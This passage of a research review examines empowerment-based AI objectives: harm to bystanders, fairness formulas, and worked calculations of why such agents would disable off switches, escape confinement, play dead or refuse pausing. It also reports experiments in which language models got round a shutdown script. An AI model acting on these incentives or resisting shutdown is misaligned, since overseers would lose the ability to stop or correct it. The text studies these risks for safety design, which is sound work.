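The researchers tested the joint objective on 106 layouts in which an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. These came from a set of 110, so rewarding only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 96% of the layouts, compared with 27% to 56% in the main experiment. The rate was higher because all 110 were versions of the hand-designed layout with the hallway. They had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and differed only in the positions of the goal and of a key that a person had to collect before entering the goal. In the other four layouts, the goal was in the hallway,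 where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box into the bystander's way.

The 106 layouts are therefore more like one situation repeated 106 times than 106 separate tests. They show that moving the goal and the key rarely prevents the harm in this situation, but they provide little evidence about how well the joint objective would work elsewhere.

Under the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. An appendix to the first version reverses the split, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. Elsewhere it was about 0.6% lower, a difference that could be chance. The joint objective mostly prevented harm and did little else to help the bystander.

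Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower than under the user-only objective, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The researchers note that an assistant that accepts this trade-off might be better aligned with society's interests, but they leave open whether it should accept it.

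Adding scores has another weakness, because a large gain for one person can hide a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that limits such trades. They first replace empowerment with a measure of a person's power based on goals, roughly the logarithm of the number of possible goals the person can attain. They then combine the power of everyone affected:

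P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summing over all the people

I is one person's power in bits, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and that the user and the bystander start with two bits each. The assistant can either push a box into the hallway or move aside:

| Assistant's action | User (bits) | Bystander (bits) | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
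| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Push the box into the hallway | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Move aside | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.42 |

An assistant that maximizes the sum has no preference between pushing the box and moving aside. With the new formula, it prefers doing nothing to pushing the box. No gain for the user could make up for the bystander's loss here, because once the bystander is down to one bit, P stays below 1 however powerful the user becomes. Heitzig and Potham built in this property deliberately and call it limited trade-off.

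Their paper is theoretical, and they leave testing to a companion paper. Any such objective also requires the assistant to know who is affected and what each person can do. The Disempower-Grid researchers raise the same problem for the sum. The problem is manageable with one bystander on a small grid, but an assistant on a busy street would need a model of every passer-by.

### When the user wants fewer options

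An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment can also get in the user's way. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase another agent's choices. The assistant opened a door for the agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the agent's way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the agent's path to keep it out of a tunnel that offered few options, even though the tunnel led to a large reward.

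Du and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested their method with people. Their 20 participants played Lunar Lander, using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. In training, it received a reward for landing at the site plus a weighted estimate of the player's empowerment. To make the estimate fast enough for live play, the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

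With the empowerment bonus weighted at 0.001, participants landed successfully in 33% of attempts, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. The copilot trained with the bonus steadied and slowed the craft, which made it easier to steer. But when the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air can still go in many directions and landing ends the flight.

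Stephen Zhao, in a discussion of Cannell's essay, cited the hovering copilot as evidence that maximizing human empowerment is not safe. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and give up their other options. Zhao's examples include tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree in protest. An assistant that maximized only their empowerment would try to stop them.

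Cannell replied that the copilot hovered because a weight was set too high, and that it worked well with a smaller one. Cannell also said the game was too short to be a fair test. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the surface, a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. Cannell also argued that people who seem to give up empowerment are often exchanging one kind for another. A submarine trip, for example, costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell friends.

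This answer works well for the lander, because a safe landing opens more options than it closes. It works less well for someone who spends money on a fine meal and eats it alone, which Cannell accepts as a real conflict between pleasure and empowerment. Zhao adds that no horizon is obviously right. With a short horizon the copilot hovers, and with a very long one an assistant might never let its user spend their savings. Cannell concedes that empowerment captures only the long-term part of what people want, and gives this as the reason for the "(almost)" in the essay's title.

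Cannell and Zhao disagreed most about how an AI should treat a person who wants to die. Cannell thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because the wish usually comes from suffering that most people would rather end in some other way. On that view, it counts in favour of empowerment that an AI maximizing it would also prevent suicide. Zhao sees an assistant that could never accept a person's decision to die as the clearest case of empowerment conflicting with what a person wants. Another participant pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries.

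The successful copilot was rewarded for landing as well as for empowerment, so its success does not settle the argument in Cannell's favour. The landing reward limited the effect of the empowerment bonus. Du and colleagues could provide that reward because they knew every player was trying to land, even though the copilot did not know where. Cannell recommends empowerment for assistants that don't know the user's goals, and such an assistant would have no landing reward to make it let the user land.

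## Why empowerment favours avoiding shutdown and confinement

The hovering copilot kept its craft in the air because landing would have left nothing more to steer. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a similar reason to stay switched on, even if its designer adds no separate reward for survival, because its empowerment is zero when it is off.

### What an off switch costs the agent

Consider again the agent on open floor, which can reach 13 cells in two steps and has 3.70 bits of empowerment. Suppose a person may press an off switch during those two steps, with probability q, and the sensor then reads "off" wherever the agent was. The final reading either shows exactly which cell the agent chose or shows nothing about its choice. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, because each message arrives intact or not at all. Its capacity is

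E = (1 − q) × log₂ K

where K is the number of outcomes the agent could reach if nobody pressed the switch. With K at 13 and q at 0.25, the agent has 2.78 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the full 3.70, a gain of q × log₂ K, or about 0.9 bits. The gain grows with the risk of shutdown and with the amount of control the agent has to lose.

If the sensor reads only the agent's position and a switched-off agent stays where it started, shutdown looks the same as choosing not to move, and empowerment falls slightly further, to 0.75 × log₂ 12, or 2.69 bits.

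A switch that only the agent controls has the opposite effect, raising empowerment to 3.81 bits by adding "off" as a fourteenth outcome. The agent values this option, as it does the cliff edge, without intending to use it.

| Who uses the off switch | Agent's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| A person, who presses it one time in four | 2.78 |
| A person, who presses it only if the agent enters one of three forbidden cells | 3.46 |
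| Nobody | 3.70 |
| Only the agent | 3.81 |

In the second row, the forbidden cells are at the edge of the agent's reach. The agent loses three outcomes but gains "off" as a new one, which leaves 11. Disabling the switch would add only 0.24 bits of empowerment, because an operator who follows a known rule adds no noise. The agent does best by taking control of the switch, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the operator is unpredictable.

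These figures cover a single state. An agent that adds up its empowerment over time, with a discount factor of 0.9, expects a total of 37.0 bits if it stays on open floor. It loses all of that if it is shut down permanently, and 24.1 bits if it is paused for ten steps. It would accept a pause of up to four steps for an upgrade that quadrupled the number of outcomes it could reach, raising its empowerment to 5.70 bits. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* likewise predicts that a robot would approach a person who could repair it, provided its model covered enough future steps to include the benefit.

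### Locked rooms

Confinement also lowers empowerment, but usually by less than shutdown does. An agent in the closed two-by-two room has 2.00 bits, 1.70 fewer than on open floor. If an agent on open floor has a one in four chance of being locked in before its next move, its average empowerment is 0.75 × 3.70 + 0.25 × 2.00, or 3.28 bits. Wedging the door open would gain it about 0.4 bits, less than half of what it would gain by disabling an off switch with the same risk.

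The difference in empowerment between the room and the open floor grows as the agent looks further ahead. The agent can reach only four cells in the room at any horizon, but on open floor it can reach 221 cells within ten steps, which gives it 7.79 bits of empowerment.

The agent would choose to enter a closed room with enough to do inside, just as it would enter Dreamland. A designer could therefore make a container acceptable to the agent by filling it with things to control, or by choosing a sensor that registers nothing outside it. The agent would still have an incentive to leave if its sensor registered the outside world and more to control appeared there.

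### Robots and game characters that kept their distance

In their 2017 paper on the Three Laws of Robotics, Salge and Polani simulated a robot and one person on a floor with obstacles, and calculated the robot's empowerment at every position. A safety device turned the robot off whenever it came within a fixed distance of the person, so its empowerment there was zero. Its empowerment was also low just outside that distance, because the person might walk towards the robot during the three steps that the calculation covered.

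The researchers used two models of the person's movement, each represented by 2,000 random paths. One model assumed the person was heading for the upper left. With that model, the area of low empowerment shifted in the same direction and its edge became sharper, although nothing else in the simulation had changed. A robot that could predict the person this well could stay closer without losing control, as long as it stood on the side the person was walking away from.

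The simulation mapped scores but did not show a robot acting on them. A robot that followed the map would keep away from people. This would prevent it from running into anyone, but it would also put the robot out of reach of anyone who wanted to stop it and of the people it was supposed to serve. Salge and Polani expected a robot driven only by its own empowerment to drift away from people over time.

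*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes the game companion that avoided its player's line of fire. In the erasure formula, the "trust" assumption that made the companion less inclined to flee sets q to zero in the agent's model, although the switch still works. The agent then scores 3.70 bits with or without the switch, so it has no reason to disable it. This solution depends on a false belief, and an agent that learned from experience would raise its estimate of q after seeing people use the switch.

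The companion protected itself even when its score included the player's empowerment. In one scene, two enemies threatened both characters. The companion first escaped death, letting the player, who had more health, take a minor wound, and then dealt with the enemies. Salge and Polani suggest that the player might prefer this, because a living companion is worth a small injury. The scene still shows that an agent maximizing a combined score can put its own survival ahead of sparing the person it serves a minor harm.

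Leu, Ristić-Durrant, Slavnić and colleagues (2013) built a physical robot that was explicitly programmed to follow a human co-worker and used an empowerment map to adjust its route. The robot kept away from walls and obstacles, and although nobody was trying to trap it, it avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person because the passage would have restricted its movement. The game companion also would not follow its player through a narrow corridor until its designers added a reward for its influence over what the player sensed. Avoiding tight spaces can therefore interfere with a task, but another term in the reward can outweigh this tendency.

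### When the incentive leads to resistance

An agent will resist shutdown only if its model includes the off switch, its horizon reaches the moment of shutdown, and it can act to change the risk.

The person-following robot did not meet the first condition, because it modelled how its surroundings responded to its own movements but not how the person behaved. A co-worker carrying a remote off switch would therefore not have changed its map. In the simulation with the safety device, the robot's empowerment dropped near the person only after the researchers included the person's movements in the model. They also calculated empowerment over just three steps, so someone too far away to reach the robot in that time could not affect its score.

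The erasure formula shows why the third condition matters. If the risk of shutdown is the same in every state and after every action, the factor (1 − q) lowers all the agent's scores by the same proportion. Their order stays the same, so a greedy agent behaves exactly as it would with no switch. A switch that the agent cannot influence is therefore safe from tampering by the agent and doesn't distort its other behaviour.

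Real operators are rarely so independent. They press a switch because of something they have seen, and the agent may be able to affect what they see. Without touching the switch, it could move out of sight, hide a fault or persuade the operator to wait. A better model of people makes these actions easier for the agent to find, but it can also reduce the incentive to take them by making the operator's decisions predictable, as in the example of the forbidden cells.

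### Rewarding a robot for being controllable

One way to counter the incentive is to reward the robot for human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from a person's actions to the robot's sensors. Salge and Polani calculated this for the same simulated floor and found that it was highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it or keep it running by stepping back. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same area, because the robot loses the control that the person gains.

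In the grid, a person who can either press the switch or leave it alone has one bit of influence over the robot's sensor, called transfer empowerment. Suppose the robot's reward is its own empowerment plus w times the transfer empowerment. Disabling the switch raises the robot's own empowerment by about 0.9 bits but removes the person's influence, which lowers the reward by w. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone if w is above about 0.9.

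That weight won't be enough for a more capable robot. If the robot could reach 1,024 outcomes instead of 13, it would gain 2.5 bits by disabling the switch. The person's influence through the switch would still be one bit, so w would have to be above 2.5. A weight that is set only once may therefore stop working as the robot improves.

The robot can also gain transfer empowerment in ways unrelated to the switch. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was then highest where the person was visible but too far away to trigger the shutdown. Their calculation rewards any consistent response, so a robot that sped up whenever someone told it to stop would score as well as one that halted.

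The term's definition creates a further limit. It rewards the robot while a person can stop it, but once the robot is permanently off, nothing the person does can change its sensors, and both terms are zero. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working and a reason to prevent anyone from wanting to use it.

Salge and Polani found no obvious way to set the weights. Putting human empowerment strictly first, in the manner of Asimov's laws, would leave the other terms with almost no effect. They conjecture that a robot maximizing only human empowerment, over a long enough horizon, would still respond to people, and would preserve itself so that it could protect the person later. If they are right, the robot would have an incentive to avoid shutdown even with no reward for its own control.

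### An assistant that refuses to be paused

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, reached a similar conclusion about a robot rewarded only for human power, measured by the goals people can attain. They concluded that if the robot had a pause button and a destroy button and could disable either, it would generally disable only the destroy button. It would leave both working if it thought the person very unlikely to use the destroy button, and it might disable both if it considered itself very helpful.

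In 2026, Heitzig and Potham worked through the case of a robot with a pause button in more detail. A person has y bits of power while the robot is running and x bits while it is stopped. Each working button adds one bit, because it gives the person another choice. The robot estimates that the person will keep it paused for a fraction p of the time. Disabling the pause button reduces the person's power by one bit, while leaving it enabled reduces it by an average of p × (y − x) bits, because the robot can't help while paused. As a rough rule, the robot leaves the button enabled if p × (y − x) is below one. In the paper's example, where y is 100, x is 90 and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1/11.

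That threshold does not match the objective as the paper defines it. For one person, and with the settings for inequality between people and over time both at 1, the robot's penalty at each step is 2^(−I), where I is the person's power in bits. The appendix uses I raised to a negative power instead, which changes much more slowly. Under the definition in the main text, a working pause button halves the penalty, but losing ten bits of help multiplies it by 1,024. The robot then allows pausing only if p is below about 1/(2^(y − x) − 1):

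| Power the person loses when the robot stops (bits) | Largest share of time paused that the robot accepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1/3 |
| 4 | about 1/15 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 |

Both calculations support the paper's qualitative result that the robot tolerates less pausing the more a person depends on it. The threshold for the destroy button is even lower because the loss is permanent.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that refusal is undesirable, because the robot refuses only when this increases human power by their measure. This defence works only if the robot is right about how much it helps. In their model, the robot treats a button press as something people do with a certain frequency and learns nothing from it about its own mistakes. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would therefore disable the button that people need to correct it. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful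 thinking" in the robot's model of the world and call for independent attempts to find failures.

They also suggest that designers could partly remedy this by having the robot assume, at every step, a small probability that it will break down or begin to act against people. The robot would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it. It would also have less reason to refuse shutdown, because people would lose less power when it stopped.

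### Agents that accept shutdown

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that lets people switch it off would still do so after a small change in its environment. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and prove results for two kinds of agent.

One result covers agents that perform almost as well as possible on a known reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it does not "play dead". Two environments are similar if their states have similar rewards and lead to similar futures. The other result covers systems such as language models, whose output changes gradually with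 the input. It limits how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as conditions move away from those in testing.

An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the environment can create such a state, and the first guarantee then fails. An empowerment maximizer would strongly prefer this state to real shutdown. Suppose a dormant agent on open floor can wake itself in one step. Within two steps it can be still dormant, awake in the same cell, or in one of four neighbouring cells. Those six outcomes give it 2.58 bits of empowerment, while an agent that is really off has zero.

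Both theorems assume an agent that already accepts shutdown, but a pure empowerment maximizer does not accept it while it has any control left. Gunter and colleagues mention a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues in which every reward is negative except in the death state, where it is zero, so the agent tries to shut down immediately. Empowerment is also zero in the off state, but it is positive almost everywhere else. The stability results would help only if something else in the reward, such as a finished task or a penalty, outweighed the value of staying on.

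In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work a secondary one. The agent would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the agent escape and reach an off button, and the outer one would be as strong as possible. An agent that became too capable would then switch itself off, while a weaker one would keep working.

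The proposal uses the agent's incentive to escape confinement as a safety mechanism. If the secondary goal were empowerment, the agent would pursue control for its own sake only while it could not reach the button. Conitzer acknowledges that it might also gather power in order to reach the button, so the proposal requires that any dangerous ability let the agent out of the inner sandbox before the agent can use it for anything else. Conitzer also worries that people would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system. The paper presents no experiments.

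### Whether avoiding shutdown implies catastrophe

An agent that avoids shutdown would not necessarily cause a disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. He disputes the further claim that they would probably resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe and people had asked them to stop.

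The most detailed experiment he discusses is by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction saying that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply.

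Thorstad takes these results more as evidence of unclear instructions than of a drive to survive. No model in the experiment was doing anything harmful, and each model's original task required it to keep working. Still, the results show that a task alone can make a model resist shutdown, and that clarifying the instructions once may not stop it.

Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left alone. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers. The agent may learn from the request that carrying on would be worse than it had thought, and if it cares about people's wishes, it has a further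 reason to comply.

This reply is much weaker for an agent that values only its own empowerment. Such an agent is certain about what it should want, so a request to shut down gives it no reason to doubt its goal. It learns only that q has gone up, which strengthens the case for disabling the switch. Its reward doesn't include any respect for the person asking. The agent also satisfies one of Thornley's more disputed assumptions, that it does not mind whether it has tampered with the button, because its reward depends on how much control it has, not on how it kept that control.

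Thorstad's main point still holds. We can infer from the value of staying on that the agent prefers not to be off, but not what it would do to people to prevent shutdown. It could move a few metres away, as the simulated robot would if it followed its map, or it could disable everyone who might reach the switch. The choice depends on which actions are available and how much control the agent would lose by taking each one. Even the milder cases matter, as Gunter and colleagues point out, because being able to shut a system down limits the damage from other kinds of power-seeking.

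Thorstad also warns that designers who overestimate the problem may give up too much to solve it. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In Thorstad's example, such an agent chooses at random whether to press a button that postpones its shutdown and gives it time to collect more coins, however many coins it could collect. An empowerment maximizer trained this way would lose its reason to prolong its operation, but it would also pass up harmless extensions that its operators wanted.

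The most important gap in the evidence from trained agents is that none of these studies trained an agent to maximize its own empowerment in a world where a person could switch it off. The agents in Crafter stayed alive, but they were threatened by monsters rather than operators. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase a person's power, and in all five runs it fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way, but the grid had no off switch. Conitzer cites agents trained on curiosity that learned to avoid dying in video games, even when death only sent them back to the start. They were rewarded for novelty rather than empowerment, and avoided death because the start of the game had become too familiar.

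Researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment by adding an operator and a switch to one of the existing grids, training an agent to maximize its own empowerment, and counting how often it disables the switch. The erasure formula predicts that the agent would disable the switch more often if the operator pressed it more often or if the agent had more options. If a greedy agent could not affect the risk of shutdown, the switch should not change its behaviour.

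## Whether a short horizon limits the behaviour

An empowerment maximizer has two horizons, an empowerment horizon for scoring each state and a planning horizon for adding up the scores. Shortening one leaves the other unchanged. This matters to a designer who might hope to make the agent safer by making it short-sighted, because an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown beyond its horizon.

### A door five steps away

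Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor, one cell wide, five steps from a door that opens into a large hall. It moves and senses as in the earlier grid. The number of cells it can reach depends on where it stands and on its empowerment horizon:

| Where the agent is | Two-step horizon | Six-step horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps from the door | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 13 cells (3.70 bits) |
| Four steps from the door | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 15 cells (3.91 bits) |
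| One step from the door | 5 cells (2.32 bits) | 33 cells (5.04 bits) |
| In the doorway | 7 cells (2.81 bits) | 43 cells (5.43 bits) |
| Deep in the hall | 13 cells (3.70 bits) | 85 cells (6.41 bits) |

With a two-step horizon, a greedy agent has no reason to move, because the cells on either side score the same as its own. It would respond to the door only if it were in the cell next to the door. With a six-step horizon, the next cell toward the door scores higher than the agent's own, and each cell after that scores higher still, so the agent walks into the hall.

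Suppose the agent keeps its two-step empowerment horizon but adds up its empowerment over time, with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in the corridor is worth 23.2 bits in total, while walking to the hall and remaining there is worth 30.7 bits. The agent therefore walks to the door, although its first four steps do not raise its two-step empowerment.

Lowering the discount factor makes the walk less valuable but does not remove the reason for it. At 0.5, the agent gains only about 0.05 bits by walking, but the walk carries no penalty, so a perfect planner would still go. Limiting the length of the episode can remove the reason, because an agent with only four steps left cannot reach the doorway and gains nothing by setting out.

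The discount factor matters more if the agent has to give up control first. Suppose the door is stuck, and the agent has no empowerment while it forces the door open but 3.70 bits at every step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would spend up to four steps on the door. At 0.99 it would spend up to 46, and at 0.5 it would not spend any.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes another way to use a short-horizon score, in which the agent calculates the empowerment of every state and plans a route to the highest-scoring one. The distance to the door then makes no difference. The calculation is feasible only in small worlds, but it shows that a two-step score does not by itself keep an agent near its starting point.

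### What an agent with two short horizons leaves alone

If both horizons are short, the agent will not take a long series of steps during which its score stays level or falls. For example, it will not fetch a key from another room to open a door in a third, because it gets no credit for the steps in between.

A greedy agent with a two-step horizon also has no reason to respond to a distant off switch. Suppose an agent on open floor has 3.70 bits of empowerment at each step until an operator arrives in 20 steps and switches it off permanently. The greedy agent would not act yet, because the shutdown is beyond its horizon. An agent that adds up the same two-step scores with a discount factor of 0.9 expects to lose a discounted total of 4.5 bits, so it would give up one step of control to disable the switch, but not two. With a discount factor of 0.99, it expects to lose about 303 bits and would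 accept any interruption that let it disable the switch before the operator came.

A short empowerment horizon can also leave an agent with no incentive to avoid confinement. Salge and colleagues note that one-step empowerment depends only on whether there are walls right next to the agent. In the middle of a locked three-by-three-cell room, an agent with a one-step horizon has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as on open floor. With a two-step horizon, the same is true in the middle of a five-by-five room. Walls the agent cannot reach within its horizon don't lower its empowerment, so it has no incentive to avoid them, provided it doesn't plan further ahead.

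These limits are weaker than they look, because a greedy agent's small gains can add up. If tools lie within two steps of one another and each immediately increases what the agent can do, an agent that looks two steps ahead has a reason to collect them all, even without a plan for the whole series.

Physical momentum can also carry an agent across a region of low empowerment. In one simulation that Salge and colleagues describe, a greedy controller swung a pendulum upright even though its empowerment fell along the way. The pendulum could not keep both its speed and its position, so the controller sometimes had only states with lower empowerment to choose from, and the best of these led to states with higher empowerment. In a maze, where an agent can always stand still, a greedy agent would stop at the first local peak in empowerment.

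A very long empowerment horizon can also make an agent passive. In a connected maze of 100 cells, an agent with a 100-step horizon can reach every cell from any other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. The agent would still have reason to avoid losses it cannot undo. Being switched off would reduce its empowerment to zero, and being locked into a quarter of the maze would reduce it by two bits. A longer horizon can therefore strengthen an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown and permanent confinement while weakening its preferences among locations.

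### What short-sighted agents have done

The published experiments include several agents with short horizons of one kind or the other:

| Agent | Empowerment horizon | How it chose actions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game companion | 2 steps | Best next state | It saved itself before protecting the player from a minor wound |
| Game opponent | 3 steps | Best next state | It pushed the player into lava and blocked the way back |
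| Assistant in Disempower-Grid | 3 steps | Discounted total over 50 steps | Bystanders lost control in 27% to 56% of layouts |
| Linked pendulums | 1.3 seconds | Best next state | A much stronger pendulum tended to hold the weaker one down |

The pendulums are good evidence that an agent can dominate without planning. Each one chose its torque by scoring only the next state, a hundredth of a second away. But its empowerment horizon covered 130 of those steps, or 1.3 seconds, so the score already reflected much of what the other pendulum could do. Shah and colleagues call this the planning horizon and leave varying it to future work, so nobody yet knows how short it would have to be for the domination to stop.

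Shortening the horizon could change what the agent seeks instead of merely making it seek less. Salge and colleagues varied the motor strength of a single pendulum and the length of the time step, which affects how far ahead the agent looks. Some settings made the pendulum swing upright, some made it oscillate and others left it hanging.

Disempower-Grid tests the opposite combination, a short empowerment horizon with a long planning horizon. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor of 0.99, so a gain on the last step of an episode still counted 61% as much as an immediate one.

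Some of the assistant's behaviour fits this longer view. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could also pull boxes moved them away from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap, then stood in the gap until the user began to move that way. The result varied a great deal between training runs. Building the gap probably took more than three steps, but the assistant could have reduced the bystander's control by accident while moving boxes for the user.

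Retraining the assistant with a discount factor of zero would help distinguish between these explanations. The assistant would then be trained to maximize only the user's empowerment immediately after each action. If bystanders lost as much control as before, the three-step score would be enough to explain the harm.

The three-step horizon may also be why assistants that could freeze the bystander did less harm under this objective than under goal inference. Yang and colleagues argue instead that, because their calculation assumes the bystander will move at random, the assistant allows for the bystander's movements rather than suppressing them. But random movements still add noise to the user's outcomes, so this explanation is incomplete.

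### What short-sightedness costs

The clearest drawback of a short horizon is that the agent can overlook delayed harm, even when its reward includes the person it is harming. Suppose a person stands in the corridor, five steps from the door, and an assistant leaves a heavy box in the doorway. The box leaves the person's two-step empowerment unchanged at 2.32 bits but lowers their ten-step empowerment from 5.36 bits to 3.91. An assistant rewarded for the two-step empowerment of everyone present would treat the box as harmless.

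A longer planning horizon would only partly solve this problem. The assistant would count the higher scores the person would miss in the hall only if it expected them to walk there. If it expected them to stay in the corridor, it would count no loss, even though it had taken away their chance to leave.

Salge and Polani describe the time horizon as "the central free parameter" in the calculation, and treat it as a critical limitation on robots that protect human empowerment. Such a robot might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. It would have to look much further ahead to allow for things that restrict people now but benefit them later. They compare these to environmental laws, which limit what people may do today in order to prevent lasting damage. A plaster cast raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it restricts movement for weeks so that a broken leg can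 heal. Salge and Polani conclude that their method is best suited to preventing obstruction and interference with immediate consequences.

A short-sighted agent can also settle for whatever it can control nearby. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for one-step empowerment may remain in a small area with many reachable states, because the reward does not require it to visit different parts of the world. Salge and colleagues cite work by Anthony and colleagues on a grid with a box the agent can push. The agent's empowerment was usually a good guide to how central its position was among all possible states, but not when the box was beyond its horizon. An agent that has found one box may therefore stay with it and never discover a better place further away.

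A longer horizon does not necessarily prevent this. The simulated robots in Ji and colleagues' experiments stayed beside the ball or the blocks, although the outcomes that counted towards empowerment lay 100 steps ahead on average. The chosen sensor covered only those objects, which probably explains more of this behaviour than the horizon does.

Designers also have practical reasons to want longer horizons. Many early horizons were short only to save computation, and researchers have looked for ways to make longer ones feasible. One method that Salge and colleagues review keeps only the few short action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends them from their end points. As such methods improve, keeping the horizon short becomes a deliberate restriction that makes the agent less useful.

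### Whether a longer view brings self-preservation back

Lengthening the horizon to avoid delayed harm may create another problem by leading the robot to preserve itself. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that looks far enough ahead will do this even if it maximizes only human empowerment. They see rewards for the robot's own empowerment, and for people's influence over the robot, as short-term substitutes for looking that far ahead.

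Salge and Polani consider a choice between giving one person a small scratch and letting every robot on Earth be destroyed. They object that a strict reading of Asimov's laws would require sacrificing the robots, and people would then lose the help and protection those robots could have given them. A robot that counted these later losses would accept the scratch, and its calculation would balance human safety against robot survival without arbitrary weights.

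Suppose a robot adds one bit to a person's empowerment at every step for as long as it works. It can save the person from an injury that would reduce their empowerment by two bits for one step, but doing so would destroy the robot. With a discount factor of 0.5, the robot's future help is worth one bit, so it sacrifices itself. At 0.9, its future help is worth nine bits, so it lets the injury happen. At 0.99, its future help is worth 99 bits, and it would allow far more serious injuries in order to survive.

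Salge and Polani did not simulate such a robot. Heitzig and Potham calculated that a robot that valued only human power would generally disable its own destroy button, which supports the conjecture about self-preservation. The result is less encouraging about obedience, because a robot that sees its survival as useful to people has a reason to resist when they try to switch it off, and that reason grows stronger the further ahead the robot looks.

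### How training extends the horizon

A trained agent may look further ahead than the horizon of its reward. Many learning algorithms train a value function, or critic, to estimate the total discounted reward that will follow a state or action. Yang and colleagues use a quantity of this kind, Q, to define when an assistant's action harms a bystander. Q is the expected discounted total of a person's short-horizon empowerment after the action. Because Q includes all later states, an action can count as harmful even if it leaves the bystander's empowerment unchanged over the next three steps.

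The same kind of estimate, applied to an agent's own empowerment, explains how the agent in the corridor learns to approach the door. In a common form of training, the algorithm adjusts its estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After the agent wanders into the hall, the estimate for the doorway rises. On a later visit, the estimate also rises for the cell before it, and the gain spreads back along the corridor. With γ at 0.9 and an accurate critic, a step towards the door from five steps away has a Q of 30.7 bits, compared with 30.0 for waiting one step before setting out. The critic can therefore give the step a higher value, even though the two-step empowerment of the next state is the same either way.

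The agent still has to reach the hall during training before the critic can learn the hall's value. Poor exploration may therefore keep the agent's behaviour short-sighted for a while, but it is not a reliable safeguard because the agent might find the door later. A time limit may not limit the agent's foresight either, because some algorithms treat the end of a training episode as an interruption and add the critic's estimate for the last state in place of the rewards that would have followed.

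In Crafter, Ji and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for both horizons. The outcomes that counted towards empowerment were 20 steps ahead on average, and empowerment 20 steps away had 36% of its immediate value. With these horizons, agents still gathered materials and made tools in the 100-step gathering phase. A designer would need much shorter horizons to prevent such chains of acquisition.

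### Training agents to be myopic

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter limit, which they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary training, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, it earns only its immediate reward and a score from an overseer who judges whether the action looks good for the future. The agent is not rewarded for setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

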